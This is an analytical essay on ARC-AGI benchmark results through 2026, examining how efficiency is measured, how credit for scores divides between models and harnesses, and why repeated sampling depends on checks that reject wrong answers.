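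The limit now reduces an entrant's accuracy very little. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 as the highest-scoring commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 by November 2026, at 95.8%. The best competition entry was less than five points behind. At the end of 2025, when Poetiq's harness had reached 54%, the difference was 30 points. These comparisons are approximate because commercial models and competition entries are tested on different hidden puzzles.

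The competition's hardware and time limit restricted how much sampling the winners could do. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* estimates that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, can generate about 490 tokens per second on that hardware, or 21 million in 12 hours. That allows about 62,000 tokens for each test input, enough for one long attempt but not a second of the same length. The o3 preview's larger run used an average of 57 million tokens per puzzle, nearly three times as many as Qwen3.8-27B could generate for the whole competition. If a team had used Qwen3.8-27B to write 2,048 programs per input, as Greenblatt did with GPT-4o, each program would have had to fit into 30 tokens.

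A team could still generate many candidates with a smaller model, or with one that writes grids directly without reasoning first. At one token per cell, a ten-by-ten grid takes about 100 tokens, so even the 27-billion-parameter model could write hundreds of grids for each input. The leading entries of 2025 partly did this. MindsAI combined answers to varied versions of each puzzle, and the ARChitects scored candidates from several perspectives. For 2026, Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation in general terms, but neither his article nor the press release gives the number of candidates Chen's system generated or its rule for choosing among them. The hardware limit rules out anything like o3's thousand long samples, but the winners could have chosen among anywhere from two answers to hundreds.

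### Counting moves

In ARC-AGI-3, the makers changed what they count. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system might save, and then measures one thing, the number of moves a player needs to complete a level of a game it has never seen. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the system takes a moves, its score for the level is

(h / a)²

up to a cap for systems that do better than the baseline. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. To save money, testers stop a system once it has used five times the human median.

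Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, divided by 15. Suppose the baseline is ten moves on every level, and a system completes the five levels in 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 moves. It wins the game but scores only 34%, because it was slow on the levels with the largest weights.

This heavily penalizes blind trial and error. The developers rejected any level that a random player would beat more than once in 10,000 tries. If retries carried no penalty, a random player would still have up to a 63% chance of beating an accepted level at least once in 10,000 tries, by the coverage formula for repeated sampling. In ARC-AGI-3, it runs out of moves long before reaching that many tries. A solver of the older puzzles can test thousands of programs on the demonstration pairs using only computation, but each test in an ARC-AGI-3 game counts against the score.

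The meaning of 100% depends on which person supplies the baseline. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By April, the ARC Prize Foundation had changed it to the upper median of those who completed the level, for example the third-best of five. Claude Opus 4.6's published score rose from 0.25% to 0.50% between the two versions, perhaps partly because the new baseline was easier.

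By September, the choice of baseline no longer mattered much for the best model. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That figure is more consistent with the 99.9% it scored with a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves than with the 62.7% it scored with the standard one. It wrote down the mechanics of an unfamiliar game as logical rules, invented a shorthand for tracking the state, and used both to plan its moves. A player cannot beat the median person on nearly every level by trying moves at random.

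With the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and reduced the cost of the run from $48,090 to $26,098. Each move requires another call to the model, so a model that reasons more but makes fewer moves can cost less overall.

A count of moves includes only some of the resources on the Foundation's list. It reflects how much of a game a system has to see and how much risk it takes, but it leaves out computation, since reasoning and retries inside the model don't count as moves. Once Astra has worked out the rules, it could in principle try a million plans internally and submit the shortest. That would be a million guesses by the standard of September 2024, but it is excellent play by the standard of ARC-AGI-3. In this respect the new measure is closer to Chollet's 2019 definition.

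### Measures that disagree

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per puzzle and calls the relationship a key measure of efficiency. A system does well on such a chart if no cheaper system matches its score. A system with a very low score can meet this condition just by being cheap. For example, a program that returned a blank grid every time would meet it with a score of 0%, because it would cost almost nothing to run.

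Case and Danger give a more serious example in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program AlexNot has no neural network. It evolves small programs and keeps those that best compress a puzzle's data. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. NVARC spent over 5,000 times as much per puzzle to solve 24% of the private set. ARC Prize's remark about guesses was aimed at pure search programs like AlexNot, yet AlexNot is among the most cost-efficient systems built for these puzzles.

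Cost per puzzle usually leaves out training as well, and including it changes the ranking again. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters. Training it from scratch and answering the 400 public evaluation puzzles took a little over four hours on one large GPU, or under 40 seconds per puzzle. It solved about 76% of them, which is roughly what the o3 preview scored with six samples on the semi-private set. The same design scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

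In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde makes a different case for small networks, based on sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. He thinks this is the most important problem in AI. The 67 cents covered the entire run, including training, but the low price mattered to him as a way to try out ideas quickly. His network learned from about 1,000 puzzles, and he leaves language models out of the comparison because they were trained on enormous amounts of data. In sample efficiency, his hobby-sized network beats every commercial model, although it can only solve ARC puzzles.

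| What one counts | What the count leaves out | A system that benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | The length of each candidate | The o3 preview with six long samples |
| Tokens | The size of the model that writes them | A large model that answers briefly |
| Dollars | The reasons for the price, and usually training | AlexNot |
| Training examples | Computation, and human work on the design | Vakde's network |
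| Moves in a game | All thinking between the moves | GPT-6 Astra |
| Energy | The speed of the answer | A person |

The last row is only roughly right, but the margin has become smaller than one might expect. If a brain runs on 20 watts, it uses about 6 kilojoules in five minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. In the competition, each puzzle gets about 12 minutes of GPU time, which takes about 50 kilojoules if the GPU draws 70 watts. Running Astra on the 55 semi-private games cost ARC Prize at least $17,000 per run, or more than $300 per game, while a person finishes a game within about 20 minutes. Astra is therefore much less efficient than people in money, although it is more efficient in moves.

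The right measure of efficiency depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know its price. For Chollet's definition of intelligence, the amount of experience matters most. For the dispute over sampling, the most informative figure is how many candidate answers a system needs to reach a given score. That number indicates how often the model is right on a single try, but outsiders rarely have it for commercial models.

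### Whether an expensive solution counts

An expensive first solution may still be a real one, even if efficiency could be measured perfectly. In December 2024, the o3 preview's larger run scored 87.5% on the semi-private puzzles, and no cheap system had come near that. Someone who applied the efficiency rule strictly would have dismissed the result. But it was an early sign of what cheap systems would soon do. By August 2026, according to ARC Prize, Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for the competition's hardware, had also scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

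Chollet could reply that the later models may not have made the same ability cheaper. He and his colleagues suspect that leading models have since trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. If so, developers moved part of the work into training, which cost per puzzle does not include, and the models have less to discover when they see a new puzzle. The o3 preview had trained on ARC puzzles too, so the difference is one of degree. But this reply undermines the use of price as a criterion, because it implies that a cheap score can be worse evidence of adaptation than an expensive one.

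The objection therefore succeeds against the strict rule, and Chollet's reaction to o3 suggests that he never fully applied it. Requiring efficiency is easier to defend for AGI, which ARC Prize defines partly by how efficiently people learn, than for progress. A method that needs 1,000 tries is an improvement on older methods that would have needed a billion, even if a person needs only three.

### After the target

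In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that closing the efficiency gap would take fundamental science. In the first test of that prediction, eleven months later, four teams closed most of the gap on ARC-AGI-2. Either researchers found the new ideas during the year, or the gap was largely an engineering problem.

Much of the improvement probably came from better open models. ARC Prize lists Qwen3.8-27B at 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 without a competition team's help, well above NVARC's winning score from the year before, although on different puzzles. ARC Prize also notes that Tufa Labs, the runner-up on ARC-AGI-2, ran a similar Qwen model locally for an ARC-AGI-3 entry, and that the team attributed its gains more to better base models and the use of images than to hand-built tools. If the same was true of the ARC-AGI-2 winners, the 12-hour limit covered only the last stage of a much longer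 effort, most of it in the model developers' data centres. That training may have involved new science, but the competition result alone cannot show it. The methods that Faisal names, symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, were both in use well before 2026.

Chollet and Knoop don't have to call the winners generally intelligent for meeting the target. Their definition requires a system to acquire any skill a person can, and the competition tests one kind of puzzle. But efficiency then decides less than their earlier statements suggested. Needing too many resources can count against a system, but an efficient system may still be a narrow specialist, such as Cognizant's network or AlexNot.

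2026 was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 competition, and Faisal reports that ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing an idea rather than applying a known one. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between machines and people as "definitionally a moving target", so a new benchmark after each success is part of the plan. That is reasonable for finding what machines still cannot do, but it makes the view that efficiency decides hard to refute, because no result on an existing benchmark could show that machines have closed the gap.

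The ARC-AGI-3 competition is a fairer test because no one has yet found a cheap solution. GPT-6.2 has scored 100% on those games with the more favourable harness, but the best competition entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. If entrants close that gap with larger open models and familiar methods, it will have been an engineering problem too.

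## Whose achievement the score is

A score on these puzzles depends on the model, the harness around it, and what the harness's designer knew about the benchmark. Changing one of these while keeping the others fixed would show how much it contributed. Developers have published many comparisons since late 2025, but few of them change only one factor.

### One model, with and without a harness

Poetiq builds harnesses around other companies' models. Its refinement loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 by 23 points, to 54%, at 38 times the cost. Chollet and colleagues mention a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5. Poetiq cannot change either model's weights, so none of the improvement came from training. But the 23 points combine the effect of Poetiq's design with that of the extra computation. To separate the two, someone would have to spend the same amount on plain repeated sampling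 from Gemini 3 Pro, followed by a vote.

Even specialists sometimes credit a model alone with a score it achieved with a harness. In the abstract of his paper on ARC-AGI-2, Land compares his result with "standalone" models and credits Gemini 3 Pro with 54.0%, but the paper's leaderboard table lists that score as Poetiq's entry.

Poetiq later put GPT-5.2 into its loop and claimed 75% for less than $8 per puzzle, The Decoder reported. In Land's table, GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90 with the same reasoning setting, so the gain was again a little over 20 points. However, Poetiq measured its own score, while ARC Prize verified the score for GPT-5.2 alone. Poetiq also changed its prompt and code to reach the result, so the harness differed slightly from the earlier one.

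Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) tests one harness on three models. The harness, 350 lines of Python, gives the model an interactive interpreter, so the model can run code on a grid and look at the result instead of working it out cell by cell. On the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Symbolica reports a gain of 10 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the system reached 85%.

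The gain from Symbolica's harness depends on the model inside it. The harness added 10 points to GPT-5.2's score and more to that of Claude Opus 4.5, which had more room to improve because it scored lower without help, at 37.6% on the semi-private puzzles. Opus may also have made more of the slips that an interpreter catches.

The score depends just as much on the model as on the method. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a method, related to Berman's, that doubled or tripled the scores of cheap models. It reached 34% with an open-weight model, a record for such models at the time, and 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the company's own figures. The same method left about two thirds of the puzzles unsolved with the weaker model, so code evolution alone does not explain the 95%.

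Money and training are the usual confounding factors, and an experiment can hold both fixed. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) tests harnesses that separate finding the pattern from writing the program. They all use one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, with its extended reasoning switched off, a strict budget and no training on ARC puzzles. Any difference in score between two of these harnesses therefore comes from their design.

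### Land's 29 candidates

Land's system solved 72.9% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It is the most useful case for dividing credit within a sample-and-select method because Land published the complete record of his public run. The system generates up to 29 candidate grids for each test input. GPT-5.2 produces 21 of them, Gemini 3 seven and Claude Opus 4.5 one. Of the same 29, eight come from reading the puzzle as text, ten from looking at a picture of it and eleven from writing code. Land varies the form of the puzzle because he expects only a minority of attempts at a hard puzzle to be right. He reasons that if most attempts were right, the puzzle would not be hard.

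If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system stops there. Otherwise it puts all the candidates, with their full reasoning, into one prompt and asks three copies of GPT-5.2 to independently rank the two best. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the system submits the two grids with the most points. A copy may also construct a new grid by combining parts of several flawed answers.

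The public set has 167 test inputs. Land's counts allow a comparison of several ways to choose from the same pool of candidates.

| What the system submits | Test inputs solved |
|---|---|
| The two most common grids | 120 |
| The judges' choices among the candidates | 127 |
| The judges' choices, with new grids allowed | 128 |
| A perfect choice among the candidates | 144 |

Coverage was therefore 86%. The judges' selection accuracy was 88%, against 83% for a simple vote, and judging accounted for only 13% of the cost. On one puzzle, twelve candidates gave the same wrong grid, eight gave another, and one was right. The judges identified that all the candidates shared the same basic rule, stamping a pattern at marked places, and that the demonstrations left unclear what happens to a stamp at the edge of the grid. They used the two permitted attempts to submit one answer for each reading.

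The table also shows that most of the improvement over GPT-5.2 came from having many varied candidates. GPT-5.2 alone solved 52.9% of the semi-private puzzles. A plain vote among Land's candidates solved 72% of the public inputs, and judging added only four points. The puzzle sets differ, but Land's scores on them are only three points apart, so the difference between the sets cannot explain much of the increase. The four points may overstate the judges' contribution, since Land adjusted their settings on these same public puzzles and ran the full test once.

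It is harder to tell whether the number of candidates or their variety mattered. Among the 130 inputs for which the system generated all 29 candidates, only picture-based candidates were right on six, only code-based ones on seven and only text-based ones on two. Dropping the ten picture-based candidates would have lost six correct answers from the pool, but ten more programs in their place might have recovered some of them. Land did not rerun the system with a part removed, because each run cost about $2,400. He calls his attributions indicative rather than rigorous.

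Land also compared nine ways of writing the grids as text and found that a poor choice lowered performance by about 10%. Detailed instructions, such as telling the models to identify objects first or to look for symmetry, lowered the score on the hardest puzzles, and he ended with a prompt of a few sentences. Greenblatt had found the opposite with GPT-4o in 2024, when better prompts helped about as much as a 15-fold increase in computation. Land gives no figures for his prompt experiments, but if both findings are right, the later models no longer needed detailed prompting from the designer.

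Land also says that AI models helped him explore and weigh alternative designs and refine the judges' prompt, while he set the direction and evaluated the results. That partly answers the complaint that GPT-4o had designed nothing in Greenblatt's system, though it is unclear from Land's account how much of the design he would have reached alone.

### What ARC Prize counts as the model's own score

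ARC Prize has to decide what to credit to a model. Its leaderboard separates base language models, reasoning systems and competition entries. Base models answer in one go, reasoning systems are tested at several levels of effort, and competition entries must solve 120 puzzles on a computing budget of $50. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, a commercial model taking ARC-AGI-1 or 2 receives the puzzle and returns a grid, with no harness and, unless ARC Prize declares otherwise, no code interpreter or other tools.

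A developer who builds a harness can submit it to a separate community list, where most scores are self-reported. ARC Prize verifies a few exceptional entries on the semi-private puzzles if their code is open. It accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other. Land's system has a verified score of 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles and scored 76.1% in his own run on the public ones, so its 3.2-point gap would slightly exceed that limit.

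For the ARC-AGI-3 games, Chollet stated a more explicit rule in July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". He allows general settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. He admits that companies will then be tested under different settings, but he finds that acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

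Most of the sample-and-select systems would fail Chollet's test. Greenblatt included solved ARC puzzles in the prompts, and Land told the models, even in a short prompt, that each cell is a number from 0 to 9 standing for a colour. But a system can pass the test and still use sampling. If a company sold a mode that drafted 1,000 answers to any question and returned the best one, ARC Prize could list its score as the model's, because the mode would be a general setting open to all customers. The same procedure would count as a harness if a customer ran it for these puzzles. Chollet's test therefore shows whether someone prepared a system for the benchmark, but not whether a score came from one good answer or from the best of many.

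### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Chollet was responding to a complaint about memory. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released in July 2026, had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced the low score to two features of the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving a record of its moves with brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A game screen has 64 by 64 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see about the last 42 screens.

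OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports the gain only for both settings together. Neither setting is specific to grids or games, so both pass Chollet's test.

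Many accounts compare the 38.3% with the 7.8% or with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Neither comparison is valid, because the 38.3% comes from the public games and both lower figures come from the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol itself scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize has been inconsistent about which set is easier. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it explained a score of 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones by saying that it had deliberately made the public games easier. In its current policy, it describes the public games as harder.

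In September 2026, ARC Prize itself tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness on the same semi-private games. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses. Its Provider Adapter harness adds the company's own memory features, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. The headline scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness at high effort, but ARC Prize also published scores at matching effort levels.

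| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness, perhaps because the model had to work the game out again at each move, but it made almost no difference with the adapter. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for more reasoning to improve them.

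These gaps come from memory and context handling, not from sampling many answers and selecting one. Neither harness plays a game several times and keeps the best attempt. The gaps still show that a score can more than double without new weights, knowledge of the benchmark or extra guesses, so a large difference between two harnesses does not prove that someone has engineered a solution to the test.

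Commentators disagree about whether Astra's better score is fair. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers, whereas TNW points out that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both descriptions can be true, since any paying customer can switch the features on for OpenAI's models but a competitor cannot use them to run its own. Chollet's rule requires only that any paying customer can switch them on. TNW's headline still gives the harness too much credit, because the adapter contains no strategy for the games and only let Astra keep its own reasoning.

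By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming the harness. The same column lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which can only be the adapter score, so the 100% is probably an adapter score too.

A developer can also raise a score without improving anything, by rerunning a test under different conditions until the number goes up. TNW reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this "benchmaxxing". This is also sampling and selecting, with whole test runs as the candidates and the benchmark as the verifier. If a score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of three points, the best of ten runs will be about 4.6 points above the average. That could decide a close contest between two models, but it could not produce a gap of 36 points, let alone four such gaps in a row.

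### What a designer can put into a harness

The ARC-AGI-3 games also show the kind of human help Chollet wants to keep out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists harness scores on the public games from 5.2% to 100%. The lowest is from OpenClaw, an agent harness with memory and the ability to run code, which ARC Prize adapted to the games. ARC Prize also built as much human knowledge as it could into an entry it calls a "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3%. The entries use different models, so the 90-point difference doesn't measure human help, but a reader who saw only the 95.3% couldn't tell where the intelligence came from.

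This kind of help may not carry over from one game to another. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers built by hand. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The average gain across the two, nearly 49 points, is therefore far from the harness's effect on either game.

In several of the best community entries, the model writes a program that simulates the game, tests the program against the screens it has already seen, and plans its moves in the simulation. Ryan Brown's entry, Retrodict, which scored 99.9%, requires any proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the model may make a real move based on it. This is Greenblatt's test with past screens in place of demonstration pairs. So generating and checking candidates does help in these games, although it does not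 account for the difference between OpenAI's two scores.

It is not clear who deserves credit for such a simulation. Brown, who designed the entry, chose to use one, but the model has to discover the rules and write the code. Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, provides an even simpler harness, with a log of everything that has happened and a loop in which the model reads from the log and writes its next plan. Its developers report a score of 99.95% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, which wrote 734 scripts while playing them. The builder of a harness deserves less credit for the score when the model has to invent more of the strategy.

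A system can include code for sampling and selecting answers without that code contributing to its score. In the first round of milestone prizes for ARC-AGI-3, third place went to "forge", which was built around a small open model, Gemma-4-31B. As Faisal describes it, forge can generate several candidate moves and have an arbiter score them and choose one. The prize-winning run had these features turned off. One entry cannot show that choosing among moves never works, but someone who read the code without the settings would have credited the prize to a method the run didn't use.

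### Varying the model and the harness separately

OpenAI's results include three of the four scores needed to compare two models in two harnesses. ARC Prize has tested Sol with the Standard harness and Astra with both. A rough estimate of the fourth score, for Sol with better memory, assumes that the memory would multiply Sol's score on the semi-private games by 2.9, as it did on the public ones. All four figures then refer to the semi-private games.

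| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 22% (estimated) |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score rises by 91 points from the top left to the bottom right. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 55 points and the harness for 36. If we change the harness first, the harness accounts for about 15 points and the model for 76. Neither order is more correct. About 21 points come from the combination, since they appear only when the better model has the better memory. One convention is to average the two orders, which gives the model about 66 points and the harness 25. The new model contributed more than the new harness in either order, and that would hold even if the estimated figure were far off. The harness would have contributed more in one of the orders only if Sol had scored above 53% with the adapter.

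The difference between scores in a column reflects what OpenAI changed between July and September, but doesn't show how. Astra may have become better at learning unfamiliar games, or it may have trained on many similar ones. The difference across a row shows how much a model's score drops when it cannot keep its own reasoning. None of the four figures measures the value of a designer's knowledge, because neither harness contains any. Measuring that would require a third column, for a harness built specially for the games.

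The sample-and-select results of 2024 leave a wider gap. Greenblatt's harness added 38 points to GPT-4o's score and Berman's added 40 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but because the models were different, we cannot tell from these figures whose design was better. If Claude had been run in Greenblatt's harness, a score near 53% would have meant that Berman's lead came from using Claude, and a score near 43% that it came from having the model revise its programs. Running Greenblatt's prompt with a single program per puzzle would have separated the effect of his prompt from that of his sampling.

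## Whether the method needs a cheap check of the answer

Greenblatt's system could write thousands of programs for a puzzle partly because testing each one on the demonstration pairs took almost no compute. Most problems do not come with such a test. If sampling and selecting works only on problems that do, high ARC-AGI scores are weak evidence about performance on other problems.

A check that is easy to run can still be a poor one if it passes too many wrong answers. In the earlier example, one program in 1,000 was right, but two thirds of the programs that passed were right, because the demonstrations removed nearly all the wrong ones. If one wrong program in four had passed, only 0.4% of the passing programs would have been right.

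Chollet and colleagues think developers can now reliably automate a type of task, without new science, if the model's training data covers the subject well enough and the task provides feedback that a machine can verify. ARC-AGI puzzles meet the second condition unusually well.

### Votes and scores in place of a test

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured what happens without such feedback. Three of their five sets of problems, covering formal proofs, programming contests and software faults, came with automatic checks. The other two, GSM8K and the harder MATH, contain mathematical word problems whose answers can be checked only against an answer key. For 128 problems from each of these two sets, they drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models. They then tried selecting the most common answer, the answer rated highest by a reward model (a network trained to score responses),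 and the winner of a vote weighted by those ratings.

On MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over that range, the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. The share of problems it got right among those with at least one correct sample therefore fell from 49% to 42%. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples.

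Voting levels off because more samples give a more precise estimate of the model's most common answer but do not change which answer that is. If the right answer appears once in 1,000 samples and some wrong answer appears 300 times, the right one will lose however long the sampling continues. A reward model could in principle pick out the rare right answer, but it has to rate that answer above every wrong one, and each new sample is another chance for it to overrate a wrong answer.

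Part of the gap may come from lucky guesses. The researchers read 105 of the smaller model's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found that more than 90% used valid reasoning. Even on problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 of the 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. A better judge would therefore have had sound reasoning to recognize, at least on these easier problems, and the levelling off reflects the selection methods of 2024 more than any limit on what a judge could do.

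Automatic tests are also sometimes wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of software faults, had tests that could give different results for the same program. Of 122 contest problems with known Python solutions, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Drawing more samples can usually compensate for a check that rejects right answers, but it helps much less when the check accepts wrong ones.

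### A ceiling that more samples cannot raise

Suppose that a system generates answers one at a time and submits the first that passes a check. Each answer is right with probability p. Right answers always pass, and a wrong answer passes with probability f. Then

accuracy of accepted answers = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they don't change the proportion of passing answers that are right.

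*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives realistic values for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a set of short programming tasks. On the harder tasks, 13% of its programs are right, and a quarter of the wrong ones pass the tests. Out of 100 programs, then, the 13 right ones pass along with about 22 wrong ones, so only 37% of accepted programs are right, however many attempts the model gets. With the same tests, that figure would be 80% for a model that was right half the time and 17% for one that was right 5% of the time. A stronger model that was right on 40% of first attempts would do better without any tests than Llama would with unlimited attempts.

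In Stroebl and colleagues' simplified model of a benchmark with easy and hard tasks, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama gets those right 87% of the time. The table shows what these figures imply as more attempts are allowed.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a right answer | Tasks with a wrong answer | Tasks with no answer | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 84% |
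| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 79% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 73% |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% | 72% |

The number of right answers rises and then levels off at 72%. Accuracy falls because the system finishes most easy tasks within an attempt or two, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where most accepted answers are wrong. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, the best limit in this example is two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the best limit is one, and if it does ten times as much, it is better not to use the model. These limits don't take into account the computation each attempt uses.

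Stroebl and colleagues also tested the idea on real programs, using two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much larger sets of tests. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the larger sets to check which of those were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

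The weaker a model was on single attempts, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Several models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. When the researchers assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they charted. When they assumed less harm, some model families could use many more attempts, and they found no intuitive explanation for the difference. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would remove much of it.

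The large gain that Brown and colleagues reported on SWE-bench Lite could include wrong programs that passed the tests, because the same tests selected the programs and decided the score. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would not have seen the gap they found if they had scored programs this way. In ordinary work, a developer may also have no finished tests to select with.

The ceiling applies to a system that submits the first passing answer. A system that groups matching answers among those that pass, as some ARC-AGI solvers do, can score above or below the ceiling, depending on whether the wrong answers share a mistake.

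### Several weak checks

Adding checks can also raise the ceiling. If each of two checks passes one wrong program in four, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one wrong program in 16 passes both. On Llama's harder tasks, the ceiling would rise from 37% to 71% with the second check and to 91% with a third such check. If all three checks pass the same wrong programs, the ceiling stays at 37%.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, a system that combines several imperfect verifiers to choose among repeated samples. The verifiers don't need to be fine-tuned on problems with known answers. The researchers found that simply pooling the verifiers' judgments was not reliable enough. Weaver did significantly better than majority voting, and it reduced the gap between generating a right answer and identifying it by an average of 14.5% across datasets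 including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Land's ARC-AGI-2 system suggests that model judges had improved a good deal since Brown and colleagues' reward model. But its judges never compared more than 29 candidates, and because they were copies of one model, they probably shared many blind spots. Land's result does not show that newer judges could find rare right answers among thousands of wrong ones, which Brown and colleagues' methods failed to do.

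### Problems that a computer can score

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system, shows what repeated sampling can achieve outside puzzles when the check is good. A language model proposes programs, a computer scores them, and an evolutionary search builds on the results, much as Berman's system did for ARC-AGI. AlphaEvolve's developers reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). On some tasks of this kind, the score can measure the goal directly. For example, if the goal is a faster program, a program that gives correct results and runs faster is a success, no matter how many slower ones the system discarded.

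Proofs are harder to score, because a convincing argument may contain a mistake. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. In a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, AI systems have to prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean. Paul Erdős posed or popularised all of them, and none had been settled by August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

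In the official test, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models settled none. The models did not sample many separate attempts, but each could keep revising its work and checking it in Lean until it succeeded or ran out of budget, so the result still depended on a check that the model could use freely.

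Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup. Across all attempts it settled five conjectures.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126, its two official successes, every time it tried them, so those results were not luck. A first inspection suggested that the six solutions to problem 74 contained three different arguments. Repeated sampling seemed to help more on the other three problems, but every success on them cost more than $300. Astra disproved problem 1 during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt cost $405. The increase from two solved problems to five therefore reflects both longer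 attempts and more attempts.

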